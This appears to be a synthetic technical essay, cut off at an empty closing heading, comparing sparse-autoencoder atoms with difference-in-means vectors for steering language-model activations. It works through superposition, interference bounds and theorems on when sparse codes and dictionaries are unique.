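# Why sparse dictionary bases might support more robust interventions than dense directions

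## Dense steering vectors, sparse dictionaries and what makes an intervention robust

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the vectors it computes while processing text, without changing its weights or the prompt. A researcher picks one layer, alters the vector computed there, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. People have used the technique to change the sentiment, style and language of a model's output, and how readily it refuses requests.

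The vector for such an edit usually comes from labelled texts, some with the property of interest and some without, or from a second network. This network breaks the model's internal vectors down into a large stock of reusable components, with only a few needed for each vector. Many researchers have hoped that each component would stand for a single property, so that an edit with one component would carry over better to new text and disturb less of everything else. The hope is reasonable, but it combines several claims. One can be true without the others, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

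### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it has one vector for each token, called the activation, which commonly has a thousand or more entries. Most steering work edits the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, from the first layer to the last.

The individual entries of this vector have no special significance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that applying an invertible matrix to the whole space, and its inverse to the weights that read from the space, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. So if the activation represents properties of the text, we should look for them in directions, which can point anywhere, rather than in single entries.

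The linear representation hypothesis holds that they do have such a home. On this view an activation x is approximately a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed direction that the model uses for one property, say "this text is in French" or "this mentions a dog", and the matching f is the strength of that property at the current token. Such a direction is a feature. A concept, by contrast, is a property that some person wants to detect or change, and nothing guarantees that the concepts people care about line up one to one with the features a model uses.

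According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that people often make together. The first is that the model writes features into the activation as a weighted sum, and the second is that the next layer can read each feature back out with a linear map. Someone who steers a model needs the first assumption to know what to add, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers will respond as intended.

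A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models fit in more features by using almost perpendicular directions, of which a large space holds exponentially many. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference because the directions overlap slightly. If two features have a cosine of 0.1, pushing the activation ten units along the first also raises the reading along the second by one unit. Models can tolerate this interference because features are sparse. Most properties are absent from most texts, so two overlapping features are seldom active together, and the network's non-linear steps can filter out small amounts of noise.

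### Steering with a difference in means

The simplest dense direction is the difference-in-means. "Dense" here means no more than one ordinary vector, computed in the activation space itself. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, set out a typical procedure. Collect a set P of texts that express the concept and a set N of texts that do not. Run the model on both, record its activations at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

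v = (mean of x over P) − (mean of x over N)

Then, while the model generates new text, replace each activation at that layer by

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Wu and colleagues compute v from 144 examples per concept and scale it to length one. They try 14 strengths and keep the best for each concept.

The method is cheap and needs no second network. Its weakness follows from the weighted sum. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, then averaging gives

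v ≈ Σⱼ (mean of fⱼ over P − mean of fⱼ over N) wⱼ

and v contains every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets. The intended feature is one of them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as contamination by other factors that co-occur in the data.

This can easily happen with AxBench's data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, but the negative examples are responses from the model that Wu and colleagues meant to steer. The positives answer instructions from whichever genre suits the concept (prose, code or mathematics), while the negatives come from all three. A difference-in-means vector for a programming concept can therefore pick up general features of code and of GPT-4o-mini's writing along with the concept itself. Sharing one set of negatives across all concepts saves money, and a practitioner on a small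 budget would probably do the same. Collecting more examples of the same kind would not fix the problem, because it comes mainly from how the two sets are built rather than from sampling noise.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

The other route starts from unlabelled text. A dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, whose weighted sums reproduce activations. To give every feature in superposition its own atom, the dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the activation has entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that older methods such as principal-component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot produce an overcomplete dictionary.

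There are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum of atoms from an overcomplete dictionary. Sparsity narrows the choice by favouring sums that use few atoms. The few non-zero coefficients in such a sum form the activation's sparse code, and their atoms are the code's support.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary together with a fast way of computing codes. It has a single hidden layer, and each unit of that layer is a latent. Latent i has an encoder vector uᵢ with a bias bᵢ, and an atom dᵢ. The SAE first encodes the activation and then decodes it:

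zᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + z₃(x)d₃ + …

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The encoder vector determines when and how strongly the latent responds, and the atom is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the atom as the latent's estimate of a feature, because the encoder vector is tuned to detect a property and may reflect other things as well.

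The standard variants differ in σ and in how they enforce sparsity. The earliest uses the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and its training minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty falls whenever a latent's values shrink, even if the same latents stay active, so the SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the K largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes the size of the support directly but makes each latent's activity depend on all the others. It also allots the same number of latents to simple and complicated tokens, whereas a later version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number over a batch.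 A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θᵢ for each latent during training. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Its penalty depends on the number of active latents, regardless of their size. Both Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen took their JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The codes are sparse. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 of about 34 million latents were active on an average token, which is less than one in a hundred thousand. But the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% was lost. Replacing an activation x with its reconstruction x̂ would therefore degrade the model's computation even before any steering.

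The usual editing procedure avoids this. Jørgensen and Hansen write it out, following Templeton and colleagues:

1. Encode the activation x to get its code z(x).
2. Compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Clamp the chosen latent, that is, replace zᵢ(x) by a fixed value α and leave all other latents alone.
4. Decode the altered code and add e back.

Because the decoder is linear, almost everything cancels, and the four steps come to

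x′ = x + (α − zᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Whatever the SAE failed to explain passes through untouched, and so do all the other latents.

### What is sparse and what is not

A sparse edit touches as much of the activation as a dense one. The code is sparse, but the atom dᵢ has the same dimension as the activation and many non-zero entries, just like v. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so the number of zeros in either vector would matter little anyway. Adding a multiple of an atom is mathematically the same kind of edit as adding a multiple of a difference-in-means vector. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) accordingly uses a single formula for both, x′ = x + αv, where v can be either one. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues also add atoms at constant strength, as they do with their other steering vectors.

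A difference-in-means direction is computed from the labelled sample, so every quirk of the sample affects it, whereas the atoms in a sparse dictionary are fixed before anyone names the concept. Choosing an atom often takes labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, match latents to the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A bad labelled sample can therefore lead to the wrong atom, but it can't change the atom's direction. However, if SAE training has merged two properties into one atom, more careful labelling won't separate them.

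The approaches can also be combined. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) takes the difference in means between sparse codes instead of between activations. Since decoding is linear, adding a multiple of that difference to a code moves the activation along a fixed direction. This direction is a weighted sum of dictionary atoms, with weights computed from the labelled sample.

The other real difference is whether the edit depends on the input. In the clamping formula, the size of the edit is α − zᵢ(x), which is zero when the latent already has the value α. This matters most for removal, because clamping a latent to zero subtracts zᵢ(x)dᵢ, which is exactly zero on every token where the latent is inactive, and most latents are inactive on nearly all tokens. To remove a dense direction v of unit length, one can subtract the component of x along it, which gives x′ = x − (x · v)v. That edit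 also depends on the input, but it changes every activation that is not exactly perpendicular to v, which in practice means all of them.

The difference between clamping a latent and adding a dense steering vector largely disappears for amplification. People usually amplify a latent on text where it is inactive, to introduce a concept that would not otherwise appear. On such text zᵢ(x) is zero, so clamping reduces to x + αdᵢ, the same constant edit that a steering vector makes. These experiments therefore compare two ways of choosing a direction, and do not test whether intervening on the latent leaves irrelevant text unchanged.

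Steering strength can also vary in ways unrelated to sparsity. Xie found that steering along an atom with constant strength often made the model repeat a single word over and over, and so let α decay as the generated text grew longer. The same schedule would work with any vector, so a comparison that uses it for only one method partly measures the effect of the schedule.

### Four demands on a robust edit

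"Robust" is a loose word of praise, but four demands behind it are specific enough to measure.

An intervention's effect should hold on new inputs. Wu and colleagues choose the strength of an edit on half of their test instructions and score it on the other half, so a method can't look good just because it was tuned on the instructions used to score it. But both halves come from the same collection. It is harder, and closer to what users of steering need, to keep the effect when the kind of text changes or when a correlation in the labelled examples no longer holds.

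An intervention should have small off-target effects, meaning changes to anything other than the intended concept. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising that latent's steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's score on a test of gender bias by 10% and its score on a test of age bias by 13%, although the latent does not necessarily activate when age bias is the topic. The gender-bias test alone would have missed the second effect, so a claim that side effects are small applies only to the effects that were tested.

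A robust intervention should preserve general ability. In the same study, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed fairly level for all 29 latents at factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. Wu and colleagues likewise found that instruction-following declined with strength for every steering method they tried. A weak edit has few side effects and doesn't harm ability because it does very little, so two methods need to be compared at equal effect on the target or over a range of strengths.

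Finally, the result should not depend on the training seed or the labelled sample. A difference-in-means vector involves no random initialisation, so the test is to draw a fresh labelled sample and check whether it gives the same vector. For an SAE, the test is to retrain it from another random initialisation and check whether the same latent reappears. An SAE's stability is the degree to which its latents reappear across such runs. Reproducibility does not measure quality, though, since a direction may reappear every time with the same side effects, and two runs may yield different atoms that steer equally well.

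### From sparsity to robustness in three links

In theory, SAEs should meet these demands better than dense steering vectors because sparsity makes the dictionary identifiable, the atoms of an identifiable dictionary isolate single features, and edits along isolated directions are robust.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, link reliable steering to identifiability. They call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, up to harmless differences such as order and scale. Without identifiability, a latent may entangle several concepts, separate training runs may return different answers, and steering with the latent may change unrelated properties. They argue that ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee without additional assumptions. They prove identifiability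 for a different design, which learns sparse codes for the differences between pairs of activations, under assumptions about how the pairs vary.

The first link is a mathematical claim that holds only under certain conditions on the dictionary and the data. Even when the data determine a unique dictionary, gradient descent may settle on a different one that reconstructs activations about as well.

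The second link is weaker than the word "isolated" suggests, because an atom can match one of the model's features perfectly without matching the concept a person had in mind. The model may spread that concept over several features. Feature directions also overlap under superposition, so even steering along exactly the right direction shifts the readings of the features that overlap with it.

Third, what activates a latent is different from the effect of amplifying it. Researchers generally choose latents by the texts that activate them, but Anthropic found that these texts did not reliably predict the effect of steering. When Shi and colleagues grade evidence, they count recovering a feature's direction separately from showing its causal role. Even if the direction is good, strong steering may also move the activation outside the range that occurred in training.

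The argument's conclusion could be true even if one of its steps is false. An SAE latent might steer well only because its threshold leaves most tokens unchanged, or because someone chose it carefully from among millions. So a benchmark on which SAEs beat dense directions would not settle whether the first two steps are true.

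## Superposition models: how editing one feature changes others

An edit aimed at one concept can change another, either because the steering direction mixes the two or because the model's own directions for them overlap. A sparse dictionary may well provide directions that don't mix the concepts, but the overlap is a property of the model and stays the same whichever dictionary atom is used.

### Mixed directions

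Suppose a researcher wants to steer concept A, say a formal tone, and concept B, say legal subject matter, occurs in 80% of the examples with A and in 20% of those without it. Let both concepts have strength 1 where they occur and 0 elsewhere, and let the model use the unit-length directions w_A and w_B for them. If the two sets agree in everything else, the difference in means is

v = (1 − 0) w_A + (0.8 − 0.2) w_B = w_A + 0.6 w_B

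Suppose also that w_A and w_B have a cosine of 0.05. The simplest way to read B from an activation is to take the inner product with w_B. Adding one unit of v raises this reading by 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, while adding one unit of w_A alone raises it by 0.05. Both edits raise the reading of A by about the same amount (1.03 and 1), but the mixed direction v has thirteen times the side effect on B.

Almost none of this side effect comes from superposition, because it would still be 0.6 in a model with a separate dimension for every feature.

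Chance also adds unrelated features to v. With 72 examples on each side, a feature that has nothing to do with A and occurs in a tenth of all texts will typically have averages that differ by about 0.05, which is as large as the overlap in the example. Thousands of such features contribute to v in this way. Using more examples shrinks these contributions but not the 0.6.

*LangFIR* (2026) gives an example from a real model. The method makes a model answer in a chosen language by building a vector from SAE latents that respond to text in that language, after discarding latents that are not specific to it. Without this filter, every measure of steering on Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply because features unrelated to language dominated the vector. With the filter, a single latent was enough to steer well. Using SAE latents did not prevent the mixing, but it separated the mixture into individual items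 that researchers could prune, which is hard to do with a difference-in-means vector.

Mixing also grows in proportion to the strength of the edit, so an edit of ten units moves the reading of B in the example by 6.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of entanglement among its hypotheses for why steering vectors generalise poorly and sometimes damage general performance.

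Paired examples can remove this mixing without a dictionary. If each text with A has a counterpart that differs from it only in A, B is equally common on both sides and cancels when the averages are subtracted. Chance differences in other features also cancel, because the members of each pair share everything else. The remaining direction is w_A, the same one a perfect dictionary atom would supply. The mixing objection therefore applies to loosely matched data rather than to dense directions in general.

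How often they escape it depends on whether anyone can write the pairs. Changing only the gender of a pronoun is easy, but making a paragraph formal without changing its length and vocabulary is much harder. The writer also has to think of B in order to hold it fixed. An SAE has an advantage here because it may separate A from B without anyone knowing that B matters, provided that its training text contains enough cases of one without the other. The SAE therefore also depends on its data, though that data is a much larger and more varied collection than a few dozen labelled examples.

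### Overlap in a toy model

Most later work on overlap starts from the small network that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. Its inputs are artificial features. Each feature strength fᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The network squeezes the list f of all the strengths into an activation x with fewer dimensions, and then tries to read the strengths back:

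x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions wᵢ. The model writes and reads each feature along the same direction, so it reads feature k by taking the inner product of x with w_k, adding a bias, and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance assigned to each feature.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU keeps the five most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. In a linear network, interference from extra features always increases the loss more than representing them reduces it. The version with the ReLU also keeps only the top five when features are dense. As features become sparser, it stores more than five, first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements.

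Adding δ units of w_j changes the reading of feature k, before the bias and the ReLU, by δ⟨w_k, w_j⟩. These inner products are the entries of the matrix G = WᵀW. If the feature directions were perpendicular and of length one, G would be the identity matrix and the edit would change only feature j's reading. Elhage and colleagues write that under superposition, a row of G looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …).

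They noticed that an adversary could exploit the small entries of G by changing many other features slightly to move an important one a lot. In their experiment, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found that more superposition makes the network less robust and that making the network more robust reduces superposition. The side effects of a steering edit pass through the same entries of G, although nobody chooses the edit to do damage.

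The harm an overlap does depends on more than its size. In the smallest example, two features share one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that x = f₁ − f₂. The network estimates the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). Shi and colleagues calculate that these estimates are exact unless both features are active at once, so the error becomes negligible as the features become rarer. But the best linear estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

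The effect of adding 1 to x in this network depends on which feature is already active. If neither is, the edit raises the first feature's readout to 1 and leaves the second's at 0, so it has no side effect even though the two directions are exactly opposite (cosine −1). But if the second feature is active with strength 1, x starts at −1 and the same edit moves it to 0, which turns off the second feature without activating the first. The researcher has to add another 1 to bring the first feature's readout to 1.

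Networks learn such arrangements because the two features are rarely active together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is on while the other is off, and the network only has to tell a strong signal from a weak one. In simultaneous interference, both are on, and the network has to treat a medium signal and a strong one as the same, which its non-linear steps do badly. Overlap in toy models mostly causes the alternating kind, so features that never occur together are the best candidates for overlap.

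Steering by amplification is a concern because adding a concept to text that lacks it can produce combinations of features that were rare in training. Superposition provides the least protection against interference in those combinations.

### A bound on the damage

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a general bound on how far an edit's actual effect can differ from its ideal effect. They assume the activation is exactly x = Wf, where W has d columns of length one, and that the model reads the features back by inner products with the same directions, with no ReLU, so the readings are Gf. A fixed matrix A turns the readings into scores, which the softmax function converts to output probabilities. The ideal model applies A to the true strengths f instead of to Gf.

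Now raise feature j by δ in both models and compare their outputs. The proof has four steps:

1. The scores of the two models differ by A(G − I)(f + δeⱼ), where I is the identity matrix and eⱼ is the list with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere.
2. The softmax at least halves distances, so the probabilities differ by at most half as much as the scores.
3. The squared difference splits into a part that depends on f and a part that depends on δ, at the cost of a factor of two.
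4. The part that depends on δ contains the sum of the squared cosines between wⱼ and every other direction.

Averaging over all the features j that one might edit gives

average squared mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² ( E‖(G − I)f‖² + δ²(d − 1)μ )

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, E is the average over texts, and μ is the coherence of W, defined here as the mean squared cosine over all pairs of different directions. Theorems on the uniqueness of sparse codes commonly use the largest cosine instead. The term with f is present even without an edit, and the edit adds the term with δ².

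The bound becomes simpler if exactly K features are active on each text, chosen at random, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance σ²:

average squared mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

With 20 active features, an edit causes more interference than the model ordinarily has once δ exceeds √20 σ, or about 4.5 times the typical strength of an active feature. Steering at several times a feature's natural strength is common enough that this matters in practice.

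The result depends on strong assumptions. W must contain the model's real features and reconstruct activations without error, whereas SAE reconstructions always have some error. Everything between the activation and the softmax must be linear, although an edit in the middle of a network passes through many non-linear layers. The simplified version also assumes that strengths average zero, while most SAEs produce codes that are never negative. Because the result is only an upper bound, low coherence guarantees a small mismatch under these assumptions, but high coherence doesn't prove that a mismatch occurs. Miller and colleagues compared coherences of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855 in a numerical test with 12 directions in 8 dimensions. Lower coherence gave a smaller mismatch, but the mismatches stayed well below the bounds.

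### How much overlap is unavoidable

An edit's side effect on other features contains the factor (d − 1)μ, which is the total squared cosine between an average feature and all the others. Welch showed in 1974 how small this total can get. With d directions of length one, the diagonal of G adds up to d, and so do its eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues can be non-zero in a space of m dimensions, so the sum of their squares is at least d²/m, which it reaches when those m are equal. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes d, so the overlaps contribute at least d(d − m)/m, or (d − m)/m per feature on average.

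Take a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions:

(d − 1)μ ≥ (16,384 − 2,304) / 2,304 ≈ 6.1

√μ ≥ √(6.1 / 16,383) ≈ 0.019

The root-mean-square cosine between atoms is therefore at least about 0.019, slightly below the 1/√2304, or about 0.021, expected for random directions in this space. Each overlap is small, but every atom overlaps with up to 16,383 others. An edit of size δ along an average atom produces spills whose squares add up to at least 6.1δ², so the spills, taken together as one vector, are at least about two and a half times as large as the intended change. With 65,536 atoms, the lower bound on the cosine rises only to 0.020, but the lower bound on the sum of squares rises to about 27δ².

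This calculation gives no reason to prefer an atom to a dense direction. The squared inner products of a unit-length vector with the 16,384 atoms add up to d/m, or about 7.1, on average over all possible directions. For an average atom, the total is at least 1 + 6.1, also 7.1, so by this measure the average atom disturbs the readings at least as much as a random direction. The atom's advantage is that one unit of the total falls on the intended feature and the rest can spread thinly over thousands of others, whereas in the mixed direction w_A + 0.6 w_B, a large part falls on one unintended feature.

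### Thresholds and linear readouts

Whether small changes spread across many features are harmless depends on the layer that receives the activation. Suppose a later layer passes each feature's reading through a ReLU with a bias of −1, so that any reading below 1 produces an output of zero. An edit of ten units along a pure atom changes a typical unrelated reading by about 0.19, which is too little to activate a feature that was off. The same edit along the mixed direction raises B by 6.5, far past the threshold. The theoretical case for atoms is strongest in this setting, but it depends on the later layer having a threshold.

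A linear readout, by contrast, lets through every spill, however small, and the weights determine whether thousands of them cancel or add up. Better reading directions don't solve this problem. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and the overlaps are as small as Welch's bound allows, the best separate reading directions cut the total error by a factor of d/m. But in that arrangement they do so by shrinking every reading by the same factor, including the intended feature's, so the spill stays just as large relative to the edit.

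Thresholds don't help when a feature is already active, because any spill then changes its reading in full. Strong edits also produce enough spill to cross the threshold of an inactive feature. At 60 units, even a typical spill exceeds 1. This may partly explain why exam accuracy fell so steeply in Anthropic's study once steering was strong.

The sign of an overlap also matters. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts positive overlap as harmful because it can switch on a feature that should be off. Negative overlap only pushes an inactive feature further below its threshold, but it weakens an active one, as in the one-dimensional example. The bound by Miller and colleagues squares the cosines, so it treats both signs alike.

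Useful and accidental connections between features can be similar in size. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine the connections that a network's weights create between features in superposition. Some help the network, while the accidental ones exist only because directions overlap, and make the network slightly worse or at best have no effect on its performance. The two kinds were easy to tell apart in a simple toy model. But in Anthropic's earlier work on a small language model, a feature for base64 text had connections of both kinds at similar sizes, and Olah and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 128 features in 16 dimensions. A threshold high enough to block all the accidental connections in such a network would also block some of the useful ones.

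### When overlap is useful

In the toy data used so far, features occur independently of one another, and overlap between them is only a drawback. Features of real text do not occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) repeats the toy experiment with words from Wikipedia. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, and equals 1 if the word occurs in a given stretch of text. The network is the same as before, with a ReLU at the end.

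They found that the network places words that occur together in overlapping directions and benefits from doing so. For example, "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". When "Christmas" is the only word present, its reading is 0.2 instead of 1, and the words around it normally make up some of the difference. Words connected with the Beatles are an extreme case, because the network barely reconstructs them in isolation but does so reasonably well in context. In 81% of the test passages that contain the word "Beatles", interference from other words brought its reading closer to the correct value. The network also filters out interference when the related words appear without "Beatles", using a negative bias and the ReLU to keep the reading for "Beatles" near zero.

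These results make it harder to say what counts as a side effect. Raising "December" also raises "Christmas", which is an off-target effect for someone who wants to raise only "December". But the network depends on that overlap to represent "Christmas" properly, so less overlap is not always better.

Correlations between features can also make a sparse edit weaker than a dense one. Adding one unit of the "Christmas" direction to an otherwise empty activation reproduces the isolated case exactly, so the readout is 0.2. A difference-in-means vector computed from passages about Christmas would also contain "December" and other companions, and would usually produce a stronger readout. The impurity that made v a bad direction for A in the first example is here part of how the network recognises the concept. However, Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the signal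 when test data have different correlations from the training data, so a mixed vector that works for this reason should be less effective on text where the correlations differ.

Correlation can also make it impossible to edit two features separately. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features, a and b, that always occur together, and gave the networks too few dimensions to represent both features in each pair. The networks represented each pair with a single direction, (a + b)/√2. No edit along that direction can change one feature without the other, whether the direction comes from an SAE or from perfectly matched pairs of texts.

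Prieto and colleagues studied single words in an autoencoder, which is far simpler than a language model. But they found similar clusters of related words, and the months of the year arranged in a circle, in a small two-layer transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far. Researchers have seen both patterns in large models, and independent features would not produce them. Useful overlap is therefore likely in real models, but it is not known how much of their overlap is useful.

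### Interference between latents in real models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether overlap between SAE latents affects what a language model writes. They used two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, with SAEs of 32,768 latents. For each target latent, they found other latents whose descriptions were largely unrelated in meaning and sorted them by the cosine between their atoms and the target's. They then steered along the unrelated latents' atoms and measured how far the model's next-word predictions shifted towards words that activate the target.

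The predictions shifted, and did so more when the cosine was higher. This relation held after Gong and colleagues controlled for the remaining similarity in meaning. Effects were much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. In a smaller test, Gemma 2 2B fell between the two on the main measure, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of latent pairs had a cosine of 0.1 or more, compared with fewer than 3% for random directions in the model's 512 dimensions. Welch's bound is therefore a poor guide to the largest side effects of editing a latent in a trained dictionary, because it limits only the average overlap.

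Overlap has larger effects in this experiment than in ordinary use. For every prompt, Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept the one that moved the predictions furthest towards the target. The prompts were also unfinished sentences that a word belonging to the target could naturally complete. Steering for another purpose, at a strength chosen for that purpose, should have smaller side effects on any given concept.

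The pairs may also have been more related than their descriptions indicated. Gong and colleagues repeatedly showed GPT-5-mini two pairs of latents whose descriptions were equally dissimilar and asked which pair was more closely related. It picked the pair with the higher cosine 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some interference that looks accidental may be the useful kind, between properties that occur together in text for reasons not captured in a one-line description.

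If the atoms are faithful to the model's own features, choosing a better atom would not have prevented the shifts in either case. Reducing this kind of side effect means changing the model's geometry, which is why Miller and colleagues went on to fine-tune a model around a dictionary trained to have less overlap. If the atoms are not faithful, part of the measured overlap comes from the SAE, and a different dictionary might avoid that part.

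## Theorems on when sparse codes and dictionaries are unique

An SAE can recover a model's own feature directions only if no other sparse dictionary fits the activations equally well. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience proved several conditions under which only one dictionary fits, long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

### How sparsity rules out mixtures

Put the activations into the columns of a matrix X, their codes into the columns of Z and the atoms into the columns of D, so that X = DZ. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why this equation alone never determines D and Z. For any invertible matrix M with one row and one column per atom,

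DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z)

so the dictionary DM with the codes M⁻¹Z gives exactly the same activations. M could mix "this text is in French" with "this mentions a dog" in almost any proportion, and more data would not help.

Sparsity rules out most of these mixtures because mixing turns zeros in the codes into non-zero entries. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and every text contains only one of them, so the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees changes the codes to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which have twice as many non-zero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved more generally that if an invertible matrix turns every code with at most K non-zero entries into another such code, and K is smaller than the total number of entries, then the matrix can only reorder and rescale the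 entries. Reordering and rescaling don't matter for steering, since a researcher chooses the atom and the strength anyway.

This argument is incomplete for an overcomplete dictionary, because an activation can have several sparse codes even when the dictionary is fixed. We therefore need to establish when the codes are unique for a known dictionary and when the dictionary itself is unique.

### Codes under a known dictionary

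A dictionary of 16,384 atoms in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has at least 14,080 linearly independent combinations of atoms that sum to zero. Adding the coefficients of any such combination to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A sparse code can still be unique if every combination that sums to zero involves many atoms.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most K non-zero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries. If the spark is greater than 2K, the difference must be zero and the codes are the same. If instead some set of 2K atoms is dependent, moving half of the dependent combination to the other side of the equation gives one activation with two different K-sparse codes. All K-sparse codes are therefore unique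 exactly when

spark(D) > 2K

Any 2,305 vectors in 2,304 dimensions are dependent, so K can be at most 1,152. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary reaches this limit, but computing the spark of a particular dictionary to check this is NP-hard. The condition also rules out only exact ties. Two very different codes may still give almost the same activation, which is just as bad when reconstructions have errors.

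Donoho and Elad published a condition in 2003 that is easy to check. It uses the coherence μ, here the largest absolute cosine between two atoms (the previous section used the mean squared cosine). Take any s atoms of length one and write down their inner products in a table. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in size. If (s − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, which makes the table invertible and the atoms independent. Setting s = 2K gives

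(2K − 1)μ < 1, or K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

By Welch's bound, the largest cosine between any two of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions is at least 0.0193, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active atoms, even for the best dictionary of this size. For random directions the largest cosine is about 0.12, and the guarantee covers only four active atoms. If even one pair of atoms has a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers only one active atom.

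In practice, SAEs use more active latents than this limit allows. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 4,096 latents, of which 80 were active at a time. The limit for a dictionary of that size is 36. Their codes may still be unique, because the coherence condition assumes the worst case, in which every overlap has the maximum size and all of them add up.

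The restricted isometry property (RIP) is less pessimistic because it concerns whole combinations of atoms. It holds with constant δ if every code z with at most 2K non-zero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If δ is less than 1, no such code can give the zero vector, so K-sparse codes are unique. The RIP also deals with near ties. If two K-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, and therefore

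‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

For δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the codes are at most 0.28 apart. Random dictionaries satisfy the RIP with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches a constant multiple of K log(d/K), where d is the number of atoms. But nobody can check the RIP directly for a trained dictionary. With 16,384 atoms and K = 40, that would mean examining about 10²¹⁸ sets of 80 atoms.

Ambiguous codes are a bigger problem for removing a concept than for adding one. Clamping a latent to zero subtracts zᵢ(x)dᵢ, so a wrong coefficient gives a wrong edit. Adding αdᵢ doesn't use the code, so it requires only the right atom.

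### Linear and non-linear readouts

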